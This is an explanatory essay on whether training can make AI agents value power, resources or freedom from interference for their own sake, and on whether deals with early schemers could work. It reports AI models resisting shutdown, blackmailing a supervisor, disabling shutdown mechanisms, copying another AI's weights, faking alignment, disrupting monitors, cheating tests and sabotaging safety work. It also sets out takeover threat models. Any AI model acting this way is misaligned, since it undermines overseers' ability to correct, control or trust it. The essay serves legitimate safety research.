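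Langosco and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a system is an agent pursuing a goal or a "device" following a fixed rule that links what it observes to what it does. They calculate how probable the system's path would be under each description. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. The method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent had produced the paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and about 7 per cent for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. They report no such calculation for the key collector, and the method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

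Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), because in their game the need for the means can disappear completely. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but a collision between a monster and a shielded agent destroyed both the monster and the shield. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields afterward, and missed apples as a result.

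Keys are a resource and shields protect the agent from interference, so the two games cover two of the three things called power. However, the agent was only partly attached to shields, taking fewer shields and more apples than it would have if it had always preferred shields. The problem also disappeared when training episodes lasted 100 steps, long enough to include times without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained that way picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

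A little variety in training can make a large difference. In CoinRun, another game that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced this error. Running right only happened to lead to the coin, so it wasn't strictly a means, but the same remedy should work for means too. To train an agent to give up spare servers when its jobs end, developers might need to include such endings in only a small share of training runs, or in many more. In a maze game, an agent looking for cheese kept using the upper right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training.

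CoinRun also suggests that an agent may not pursue what its training taught it to value. The learning method trains an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, an actor guided by those estimates would have stopped there, but the trained actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. So an agent may not pursue compute even if training produces a high value estimate for holding it, like the one in the learning table.

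These agents had all finished learning when the tests began, but Shah and colleagues also studied one that kept learning. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, earned almost nothing for a long time and eventually learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that a cleared forest never grew back, the agent still cleared it and then couldn't recover. Further learning can correct an agent that pursues a means too far, but only if its mistake leaves it something to learn from.

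### When the reward itself contains the mistake

The key collector had a correct reward and learned the wrong thing from it. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, the agent instead acts correctly on a faulty learned reward. That reward is accurate except that it assigns the means a twentieth of the end's value.

If the end is worth 20, staying at the means appears to yield 1 per step. With an average wait of 19 steps between attempts, a full round takes 21 steps and appears to yield 21, which is also 1 per step, so the agent is indifferent. If the wait is longer, like the 100 steps in the earlier calculation, the agent stays at the means forever, but if it is shorter, the agent keeps completing rounds and the mistake does no harm. The result depends on how much more often the agent can have the means than the end.

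Marklund and colleagues cite a similar case with real agents, a 2018 experiment that trained them to play Atari games using learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, where progress seemed likely, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The agent on the ladder and the one with the useless keys have different faults. Hardening is a change in what an agent pursues while its reward stays the same, but the ladder agent was already being rewarded for the means as an end. Training in more varied mazes would probably help the key collector. More training would only make the ladder agent better at staying on the ladder, so its developers would have to correct the reward.

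Marklund and colleagues apply the idea to shutdown. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down, and the learned reward function also rewards each step toward shutdown. The agent could then collect more reward by repeating the early steps and never finishing. The researchers describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. One could equally say that the agent stays on as a means to more of the mistaken reward, in which case giving it that reward directly would remove its reason to stay on.

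### Shutdown and unfinished work

Language models can also keep using a means after it has become pointless. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression containing them. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before giving the answer. No reward had strengthened this habit. The model was following the pattern of the examples, so imitation alone can sustain such a habit in a language model.

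Shutdown tests are the best-known experiments on whether language models value their own survival. In the study with the maths problems, Grok 4 resisted shutdown the most after being instructed to comply. Thorstad reports that it still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the instructions specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. The figure fell to 2 per cent when a clearer instruction gave shutdown priority over all others. In the follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three other models with clear instructions complied even after learning that a more capable system would replace them. If they had a strong desire to survive, it should have appeared in that test.

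The same researchers also ran something close to a devaluation test. They asked the models to shut down only after they had handed in their answers, when staying on no longer helped with the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. This is good evidence that the earlier resistance came from trying to finish the work. It doesn't rule out a mild desire to keep running, because the models might have cared more about obeying. In its written reasoning in the original version, Gemini also often wrote that the shutdown message might be a trick or part of the puzzle.

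Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's behaviour published with its release in 2025, includes a more dramatic result. In the experiment, as Thorstad describes it, the model worked out from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a Google DeepMind team later traced such findings largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. When prompts left out this emphasis, the risk of sabotage or scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing.

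Other tests also suggest that the behaviour depends on the goal in the prompt. *SchemeArena* (2026) measured how often agents schemed with and without an explicit long-term goal. With such a goal, the rates were 81 per cent for Qwen3-8B, 79 per cent for Qwen3-32B, 76 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 per cent for o1. These are older models, but newer ones seem just as sensitive to wording. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found that phrases urging Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to think long-term and act independently had opposite effects in two prompts. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) audited Gemini models as coding and research agents and found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated runs. Much of it came from overeagerness, including excessive role-playing. Making the settings more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring sabotage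 close to zero.

An AI that wanted power for its own sake shouldn't depend so heavily on others to give it a goal, so these results fit the classic account better than Turner's, at least for the models tested. But the tests mostly check for sabotage and deception, which Turner's weak case doesn't involve, so an agent that rented one more server than it needed would pass nearly all of them.

### What models say they prefer

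*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested what 23 language models prefer by having them choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each outcome. They also scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and checked whether the models tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

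The models moderately favoured power that involved no coercion, and this tendency was no stronger in more capable models. Most of the more capable models were strongly averse to coercive power, which depends on physical force, but a few favoured it. The correlation between power and preference doesn't show why a model likes an outcome. It might favour property rights for AIs because they seem fair, or because an AI with property could do more good. A model also gives up nothing by answering "A" or "B", so its answers are weaker evidence than choices that require it to give something up.

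The same paper also tested whether models value means only for the outcomes they lead to. Each of 20 scenarios had two starting situations and two final outcomes, one good and one bad. One start might lead to the good outcome 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that cares only about outcomes should value the starts at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' preferences came closer to this pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. Valuing one of the starts for its own sake would have weakened the fit. This is modest evidence that more capable models distinguish means from ends, although the test concerned means in general, not power.

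*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices more consequential by having 20 models do the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to themselves. These preferences were stronger in more capable models, and training objectives don't explain many of them. So models can acquire preferences that nobody set out to give them, as the argument for hardening requires. But the main findings don't include a preference for power, and a choice between alphabetizing words and writing something creative couldn't reveal one, because neither task offers any power.

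A model with a settled desire for survival or resources should show it in mostly the same situations after each stage of training. In Alparslan and colleagues' OLMo-3 results from the last section, 19 tasks drew instrumental answers from the 7B model after training on examples. Only 11 of those still did after training on preferences, even though the total had risen. By the end of reinforcement learning, six of the 19 were left, along with three new ones. Some of this turnover is probably noise, because the two AI judges often disagreed about which answers were instrumental. Even so, it looks more like shifting responses to particular prompts than a stable desire.

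### When cheating spreads

Experiments on reward hacking are closer to Turner's argument, because in most of them training rewards one kind of behaviour and researchers then look for others. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by overwriting the tests meant to check a program. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) summarises two 2025 studies in which reward hacking led to worse behaviour. Taylor and colleagues trained models on example conversations in which an assistant cheated, and some of the models then misbehaved in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about the available cheats, then trained it with reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks. The model went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and pretend to be aligned.

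The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS and left three ways to cheat in a set of programming problems. In one version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the cheats. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models failed to. Golechha and colleagues ran each model twice and tested the four runs that had learned to cheat for several kinds of misbehaviour:

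| Run | Disrupted a monitor | Framed a colleague | Overall misalignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Disrupting a monitor is the closest sign of a desire for freedom from interference. It was uncommon, and least common in the run with the worst overall score. Framing a colleague accounts for most of the damage, but it doesn't give an agent more resources or control. The behavior that spread from the cheating looks more like general dishonesty than a growing desire for power.

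Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wider range of coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was about to do so. Both still scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before the training.

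Another of their tests closely resembles the example of the spare servers. A model had to speed up some parallel computations and could do so by acquiring more processors than it was supposed to have. It cheated more and more as training went on, but mainly by doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the results, which required no extra processors. An agent that valued computing capacity for its own sake should have preferred to take the processors. The model was apparently pursuing a fast measured time by whatever method worked. However, its training had rewarded cheating in general, not acquiring hardware, so a preference for acquiring processors had little chance to form.

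Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of tricks and only a weak inclination to use them. This fits the possibility that an AI trained on tasks where power is useful learns how to gain it without coming to want it. They acknowledge that nearly all their tasks involved software and that longer or better-tuned training might have had a broader effect.

### Characters from human text

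Before a language model is rewarded for doing tasks, it is trained on text that includes stories about rulers who cling to office and computers that refuse to be switched off. When a test resembles one of these stories, the model may simply continue it. This could explain behaviour that looks very much like a desire for control, even if gaining power never helped the model earn reward in training.

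In a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, models learned to write insecure computer code by copying examples. Some then asserted, in conversations unrelated to code, that humans should be enslaved. The training involved no reinforcement learning, and insecure code brings the model no power, so a means hardening into an end can't explain the change. The models seem to have inferred what kind of character would write such code and adopted that character's other opinions.

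Golechha and colleagues found a related effect in two of their models, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Both became more misaligned from training on the invented documents about cheating, before they had received any reward for cheating. The smaller version of each model showed no significant change, and neither did the model in Anthropic's study.

How far a behaviour spreads also seems to depend on how the model interprets it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to cheat. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models that cheated ended up about as well behaved as the ones that didn't. They still earned rewards for cheating, so the rewards alone can't have caused the wider misbehaviour. Training a model on documents saying that cheating is compatible with good behaviour did not give the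 same protection, although the model professed this belief even under hostile questioning. A model's stated view of its own character may therefore be a poor guide to how it acts.

Experiments on loyalty between AIs are harder to explain by the wording of the goal. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked models to evaluate another AI or manage its files at a fictional company, where doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. The prompts contained no instruction to protect the other AI and, according to Kahn, no emphasis on the importance of the task. Gemini 3 Flash still disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good history with the other AI. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials.

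These models were pursuing something that nobody had assigned, and it involved controlling a shutdown mechanism, but it is doubtful that they wanted power. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when another AI was present, but in only 1 per cent when it was alone. A model that valued its survival for its own sake should resist shutdown even when alone. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave its peer without a partner, which is a reason to survive for the peer's sake.

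*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, the researchers found no significant difference between how much the models protected people and how much they protected AIs. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AIs and suggests behaviour more like a kind colleague's, which models could easily have learned from human text or from safety training to avoid harm. The replication also tracked the 7B version of OLMo-3 through its later training. The total rate of misbehaviour should have risen if rewards had been building up the tendency, but it hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent. Within that total, copying weights became rarer and pretending to be aligned became more common.

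Potter's team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. Kahn lists the explanations they consider: role-playing, patterns from training data, an overextended idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve. These can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an AI that consistently plays a character who wants power will act much like an AI that wants power. Training data and rewards could also both contribute. A model might get the idea of hoarding computing capacity from stories and come to act on it because training rewarded hoarding.

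### An experiment that could settle it

None of these experiments combines a capable language model, a long history of reward for acquiring something, and a test in which that thing has become useless. The game experiments had the reward history and the test, but their agents could barely plan. The shutdown studies used capable models, but nobody had trained those models with rewards for staying on.

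A better experiment would train many copies of one language model, half of them on varied jobs in which renting spare server capacity raises the chance of success. The other half would do the same jobs with the capacity already provided, so they would succeed equally often without acquiring anything. Each training run would stop when the job was done, so neither group would learn what to do with servers afterwards. The researchers would then let a last job end, as happened with the agent that had spare servers, and see which copies renewed the lease.

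Several variations would help to identify the motive. The researchers could make the instructions vague or clear, break the usual rental page, or put the same decision into a story about an AI under threat. The explanations predict different results:

| What drives the agent | Vague instructions | Clear instructions to cut costs | Usual page broken | Story about a threatened AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
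| Desire for capacity itself | Renews | Renews if the desire is strong | Looks for another supplier | Little change |
| Finishing the task | Lets the lease lapse | Lets it lapse | Stops | Little change |
| Unclear instructions | May renew | Lets it lapse | Stops or asks | Little change |
| Habit | Renews | May renew | Stops | Little change |
| Character from human text | Lets it lapse | Lets it lapse | Stops | Renews much more often |

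The comparison between the two groups matters most. If both renew equally often, the reason can't be that training rewarded one of them for acquiring capacity. If only the rewarded group renews, and it also looks for another supplier when the page is broken, hardening becomes the best explanation. The researchers could add the tests from the last section, such as offering to finish a job for the agent if it hands over its servers.

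The experiment would need many separately trained models. If 5 per cent of the control runs and 15 per cent of the others ended in renewal, about 140 independent runs per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. However, runs of a single trained model aren't independent evidence about training. The two Olmo 7B models in the table of cheating results had the same kind of training, but one framed a colleague in 65 per cent of tests and the other in 39 per cent. With one model per group, chance alone could produce a large difference.

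The setting should also be ordinary, such as a billing page, because a blackmail plot is more likely to make a model identify the scenario as a test or associate it with a film. Researchers could check the influence of stories more directly by repeating the experiment with a model whose original training text left out fiction and debate about AIs seizing power. This would be expensive, but Olmo 3 would be a reasonable starting point because its developers have published the whole training process.

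If some agents kept their servers, the researchers could raise the rent until those agents gave them up. The rent at that point would measure how much each agent wanted its servers, and so roughly what someone would have to offer it to give them up.

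## Does valuing power mean wanting to dominate others?

An agent could want a great deal of power without caring that people had a thousand times as much. Wanting to dominate others is a further desire, either to have power over them or to have more power than they do. Raising the rent on an agent's servers would show how much it wanted them, but not whether it minded others having more.

### A larger total or a larger share

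Suppose the company also runs a second agent. After the last job, it lets the agent with the spare servers choose between three ways of dividing capacity:

| Offer | Its own servers | The second agent's servers | Its share | Can the company take its servers back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger total | 1,000 | 5,000 | 17% | Yes |
| Larger share | 200 | 50 | 80% | Yes |
| Protected | 100 | 5,000 | 2% | No |

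An agent that wants resources takes the offer that gives it the most servers, even though the second agent gets five times as many. An agent that wants to rank above others takes the offer that gives it the larger share, even though it gets 800 fewer servers. An agent that wants people to leave it alone takes the protected servers, although that offer has the fewest. If the company withdrew the protected offer, this agent would have no reason to prefer either of the other two, because the company could take back the servers in both cases.

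Real desires would probably mix wanting power with wanting more of it than others have, and even a mild concern with rank can decide the choice. Suppose an agent can choose a larger total (1,000 servers, while another agent gets 5,000) or a larger share (200 servers, while the other gets 50). It gains one point for each server it has and loses k points for each server the other agent has. The larger total is then worth 1,000 − 5,000k and the larger share 200 − 50k, so the agent prefers the larger share once k is above about 0.16. With k at 0.2, it cares five times as much about its own servers as about the other agent's, yet it scores the larger total at 0 and the larger share at 190, because the larger total gives the other agent so many servers. People together have far more than any single AI, so even an AI with a mild concern for rank might strongly object to what they have.

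Wanting command, or power over others, is different from wanting rank. A manager can direct people who earn more than she does. An agent that wanted command would value deciding how many servers the second agent got, even if it chose to give that agent 5,000.

### Paying to decide for oneself

A job with authority usually brings money and independence too, so it is hard to tell from people's careers which of these they want. Economists have separated these motives in laboratory games. In some, one player can either make a decision that affects both players' earnings or hand it to the other player. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening found that people handed the decision over too rarely, even when doing so would have earned both players more.

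In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) attributed part of this reluctance to the value people place on the right to decide. That value was higher when more money was at stake and when the two players' interests were better aligned. But a player who keeps the decision gains power over the other player's earnings and also stops the other player from having power over theirs. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish between these two motives with their design.

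*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports a quiz experiment in which participants could control a result without having power over anyone else. They chose whether to bet that they would answer a question correctly or that a partner would, and the partner didn't know about the bet when answering. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time to maximise their expected earnings, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to control the result themselves.

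Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, tried to measure separately how much people value freedom, power and protection from interference. In their terms, people have freedom when their preferences determine what they get, and power when their preferences determine what someone else gets. They experience interference when someone else's preferences determine what they get. Participants bid in an auction for the right to make a choice that affected both members of a pair, and the researchers varied how much freedom, power and protection from interference that right gave. A high bid also reduced uncertainty, so the researchers measured each person's attitude to risk in another game.

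On average, participants valued the right to choose at about 20 per cent of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, beyond what it helped them earn. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of participants, depending on the treatment and the statistical model. Neri and Rommeswinkel found only weak evidence that people enjoyed having freedom of choice or power over others.

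Psychologists have found something similar outside economic games. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies across Europe, the United States and India that compared two ways of experiencing a powerful position, as influence over others and as autonomy from their influence. Only the experience of autonomy predicted a desire for power. Gaining autonomy also satisfied that desire, while gaining influence didn't.

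People can keep wanting something after they get it, so the last result doesn't necessarily mean that those who desire power want something other than influence. Mill's misers wanted more money the more they had, and someone who loved influence might react the same way. But that wouldn't explain why the experience of influence didn't predict the desire for power.

Influence doesn't reliably bring autonomy either. A minister who directs thousands of officials may have little say over her own day. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined new data from 298 people with existing data from 498. People who lacked autonomy tended to lack influence too, but people with a lot of influence didn't tend to have more autonomy.

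### Paying to decide for somebody else

Some people value power over others even when it brings them nothing. Pikulina and Tergiman (2019) tested this in *Preferences for Power* with a two-part game played by 288 undergraduates. By default, a player and a partner each received $12.30. In the first part, the player could set the partner's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30, for a price of up to $2.

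A player might pay because they wanted the partner to receive a particular amount. To test this, the researchers offered players the outcomes they had already chosen in a second part, but as fixed options. For example, a player who had paid $1 and given the partner $16 now had two options: $11.30 for themselves and $16 for the partner, or $12.30 each. A generous player should give up the dollar again, while one who had paid for the experience of deciding should keep it.

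About 28 per cent of participants paid only when they could decide what their partner received, and they gave up more than 10 per cent of their potential earnings to do so. Another 19 per cent or so cared about how much the partner received, and some of them also valued deciding it. In total, about 36 per cent valued power. About 47 per cent never paid. Almost nobody paid purely for power when the partner was a charity, or when paying meant that a computer would pick the partner's pay at random. So the participants who paid for power wanted to determine what happened to another person, not just to have a choice to make.

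The same results suggest that few of them wanted to rank above their partners. Someone who did could have paid $1, given the partner $5 and finished $6.30 ahead. In the second part, that person should have paid the dollar again to avoid a tie, and the researchers would have classed them as caring about what the partner received. But 93.8 per cent of the participants classed that way always gave the partner the maximum, so only roughly 1 per cent of all participants could have been paying consistently to keep somebody below them. Those who paid purely for power chose amounts across almost the whole range, and took the equal split when they could no longer decide the amount.

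The game could have missed a weak desire for rank, because prices rose in steps of 25 cents. It was also anonymous, and people may care about rank mainly when others can see it. *Allure of Power* (2025), another study built on this kind of game, treats recognition and discretion over what others receive as separate attractions of power.

In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) ran a larger experiment with 1,800 people in six countries to test whether people value having any such power at all. They showed each participant two ways of paying a pair of strangers and adjusted one until the participant had no preference. Someone might find 2,000 points each about as good as 3,000 for one stranger and 1,600 for the other. The participant could then pay to choose between those two options for a new pair of strangers, or let another person choose. Neither option affected the participant's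 own earnings, and the choice was private.

For 1,514 people, the researchers could find two options that seemed equally good. Of these people, 41.4 per cent paid to choose, 39.8 per cent would pay nothing, and 18.8 per cent gave up money to avoid choosing. Those who paid to choose were willing to spend an average of 8.2 per cent of their 2,000 points, or about 14 pence. Because the sum was so small, the experiment shows that the desire to choose is common but gives little evidence of what people would do for a larger prize. About a third of participants made some inconsistent choices, so the two options may not have been equally good for them. Consistent participants were willing to pay slightly less on average, but still clearly more than zero.

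People who paid more for this power tended to care less about equality and scored higher on a questionnaire that measures preference for social hierarchy. But those who paid to choose didn't score significantly higher than the rest on wanting control over their own lives. In people, wanting power over others therefore seems to go with some liking for hierarchy, and to be largely separate from wanting to run one's own life.

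These findings seem to conflict with Neri and Rommeswinkel's weak evidence for a love of power, probably because participants had different things to lose. In the auction, a losing bidder let someone else decide what both of them got, while in the last two experiments nobody could change the participant's own pay. Many people seem to want both power over others and freedom from interference, and to care more about avoiding interference when both are at stake. Researchers could run the two-part game on AI agents with servers in place of dollars, and see whether an agent gives up servers to set another's allocation or only to prevent others from setting its own.

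### Whether dominance had to evolve

People's desire to dominate may be no guide to AI. In 2019 the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that this desire comes from a survival instinct, which AI never had to evolve. In our ancestors, intelligence evolved alongside that instinct because it helped them survive. LeCun and Zador conclude that AI can have intelligence without the instinct, and that its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it", in a passage quoted in *The Selfish Machine*. The psychologist Steven Pinker has made much the same argument. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun later added that even among people, the smartest aren't the dominant ones.

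The argument is a good reply to the claim that a clever enough machine will want to rule because it is clever. It is also a reason to be cautious about the experiments, since players who pay to set a stranger's earnings may be acting on an inherited taste that no AI shares. Even if people inherit this taste, most participants in both experiments on power over others wouldn't pay for that power when it brought them nothing else.

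But Turner expects a desire for power to come from rewards in training, not from intelligence itself, and that could happen without evolution. LeCun and Zador's conclusion also assumes that an AI will have the goals people set for it, when the question is whether training gives it others.

Dominant behaviour needn't come from a drive to dominate, either. A LessWrong post replying to LeCun, *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans, humans ... will still be the "apex species"*, points out that animals often dominate others to get the best mates or the largest share of the food.

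*The Selfish Machine* questions whether AI escapes natural selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes how, when people try to destroy something that copies itself, selection favors the variants that best evade destruction. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. If AIs copied themselves with small variations, the ones hardest to delete would spread in the same way.

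Selection among AIs needn't produce desires at all. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives the example of a moth that has deceptive markings on its wings but no idea that it is deceiving anyone. If selection did give AIs desires, the most likely one would be to avoid deletion. Survival doesn't require high rank. Resistant bacteria, for example, flourish without it. High rank helps social animals because it brings food and mates that others then can't have. Selection would favour it among AIs only if they competed for something similar, such as a fixed supply of computing capacity. For now, developers mostly decide which models to copy, so a model is more likely to be copied if it pleases them than if it evades them.

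### When training rewards being ahead

Even without evolution, training can reward dominance if an agent's score depends on how others do. Suppose two agents work for rival companies. In a given week, one of them can either finish three extra jobs, or finish one extra job and book capacity its rival needs, so that the rival finishes three fewer. If training counts only the agent's own jobs, the first option earns more, 3 points to 1. But if it counts the agent's lead over its rival, blocking the rival earns more, 4 points to 3, so training reinforces it.

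Games such as chess and Go always score players in this way, since one side can win only if the other loses. A program that learns from such games may not want to outrank its users, because it faces rivals only on a board and what it learns may apply nowhere else. A general desire to be ahead seems more likely in a language model that trains on many different contests, such as auctions, negotiations and debates. The winning moves would differ between contests, but success would always come with being ahead, just as success in the earlier example came with spare capacity whatever the job was.

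The common training method that compares several attempts at the same task gives an agent no reason to hold others back, even though it strengthens only what happened in above-average attempts. One attempt can't lower another's score, so the only way to come out above average is to do the task better. Business tasks may not reward rank either. An agent trained to make a profit does well by earning more, and gains from a rival's losses only when those losses bring it customers.

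Training might instead reward an agent for being in charge. If it directs a team of other agents and receives a reward whenever the team succeeds, training will reinforce giving instructions and getting the others to follow them. The agent might then come to value being in charge, much as Pikulina and Tergiman's players valued setting someone else's pay. It wouldn't need to have more resources than its subordinates, and might give them most of the servers.

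### When people hold the off switch

An agent could turn against people without caring about command or rank. Suppose it wants only to keep 100 servers, and there is a 2 per cent chance each month that the company will take them back. The chance that it still has them after a year is about 78 per cent, and after five years about 30 per cent. If it wants to keep them indefinitely, the company's power to take them back is a serious problem for the agent.

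The agent could deal with that problem by asking for a guarantee, making itself too useful to switch off, moving to servers the company can't reach, or disabling the people and systems that could stop it. The last option would look like a bid for dominance, and it would make little difference to the people affected that the agent had no interest in ranking above them.

The need for security can grow much as a desire for rank does. An agent that can't rely on a guarantee has to be strong enough to resist anyone who might interfere, so each improvement in the company's security gives it a reason to seek more power. The two motives differ when people are powerful but can't use that power against the agent. An agent that wants to be left alone wouldn't object to a very rich company that couldn't touch its servers, while one that wants to rank first would still object to the company's wealth.

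Even if LeCun and Zador are right that AI won't inherit an urge to dominate, people could still lose control to an AI that only wanted them out of its way. How far such an AI went would depend on how well it could protect itself by gentler means and what else it valued.

### What each kind of training would produce

A desire that comes from reinforcement should follow whatever went along with success in training. In the simple learning table, holding compute gained value because it came before reward. How much compute others held played no part, so the agent had no reason to value having more than they did. The same reasoning suggests what each route from means to end would most plausibly produce:

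| Route | What goes along with reward | Most plausible desire |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of job in which spare capacity helps | Having more, whatever others have | Resources |
| Human judges who favour runs that end in a promising position | Money, access or authority that looks useful later | Usually resources, sometimes command |
| Long tasks that fail when the agent loses access or stops running | Staying connected and keeping permissions | Freedom from interference |
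| Contests that score the agent's lead | Having more than a rival | Rank |
| Directing teams of other agents | Others following its instructions | Command |

Turner's examples mostly belong in the first and third rows of the table. The AI that buys slightly too much compute wants resources, and the one that copies itself "just in case" wants protection from interruption. In Kokotajlo's account, a model stops reasoning about why it gathers things and comes to want whatever it was gathering, which for most tasks is also resources. A character learned from human text could want anything in the table, including rank, because people have written about all of it.

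Some desires for dominance fit none of these routes. For example, Carlsmith describes an AI that wants AIs as a group to be in charge. It would want people to lose their position, but would not seek a higher one for itself. It is not obvious why training that rewarded an agent's own success would instil this desire.

For an agent that does ordinary office work, a desire for resources is the most plausible result of hardening, if hardening happens at all. A desire for freedom from interference is the next most plausible, because long tasks fail when an agent loses access. Developers can weaken that link by letting agents resume interrupted work without losing points. A desire for rank would need training that repeatedly rewarded being ahead of others, and most office work doesn't reward that. Developers who train agents in contests could reduce the risk by scoring what each agent achieves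 instead of its lead, though this isn't possible in a game like chess, where the only achievement is beating the opponent.

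## Which desires for power an offer could satisfy

Even if training made an AI want power for its own sake, people might still be able to make a deal with it. Its desire might be like that of people who love money but are happy with a comfortable pension, or like that of people who always want another million. What the AI would accept depends on how much it values getting part of what it wants and what it could expect if it refused.

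### What the company offers and asks

Redwood Research's proposal for deals with early schemers begins with a story set in 2028. A company uses a secretly misaligned AI to automate its software engineering. The AI would like to seize power but knows it would probably fail, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research. The company never finds out, and nine months later it deploys a stronger misaligned AI, which eventually leads to a takeover. Redwood Research thinks a deal with the first AI could have kept the company from deploying the second.

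In such a deal, the company would give a foundation money earmarked for the AI. An AI can't make contracts in its own name, so the foundation's trustees would represent it. The AI could spend part of the money on anything harmless once the company had checked some of its help. The rest would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its word. The AI might buy computing time to think about its own values, support a cause, or run copies of itself. In return, besides confessing and reporting security holes, the AI would give honest research advice, reveal any secret signals its copies use to collude, and not try to take over the company.

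Redwood Research lists five properties that make an AI a good candidate:

- It acts strategically and, without a deal, consistently sabotages safety work.
- It can learn about the deal in a way that makes it keep to the deal in other conversations.
- It probably can't take over, or create a successor that shares its interests and can.
- It trusts people enough that they don't have to make an unreasonably high offer.
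- It has wants that people can satisfy fairly cheaply, and doesn't want them to do anything they find abhorrent.

A desire for power makes the last of these doubtful.

### Why the AI has to be early

Redwood Research calls an AI "early" if it has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. That includes indirect routes, such as helping a more capable successor to win. A powerful AI with a good chance of gaining control could ignore the offer and try to take over.

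Redwood Research considers three reasons why a successor might then serve the early AI's goals, and doubts all of them. The successor might happen to have similar goals, but training could easily produce different ones. It might reward the early AI for its help, but the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists. Or the early AI might secretly influence the successor's training, but it would have to succeed where the company had failed, without anyone noticing.

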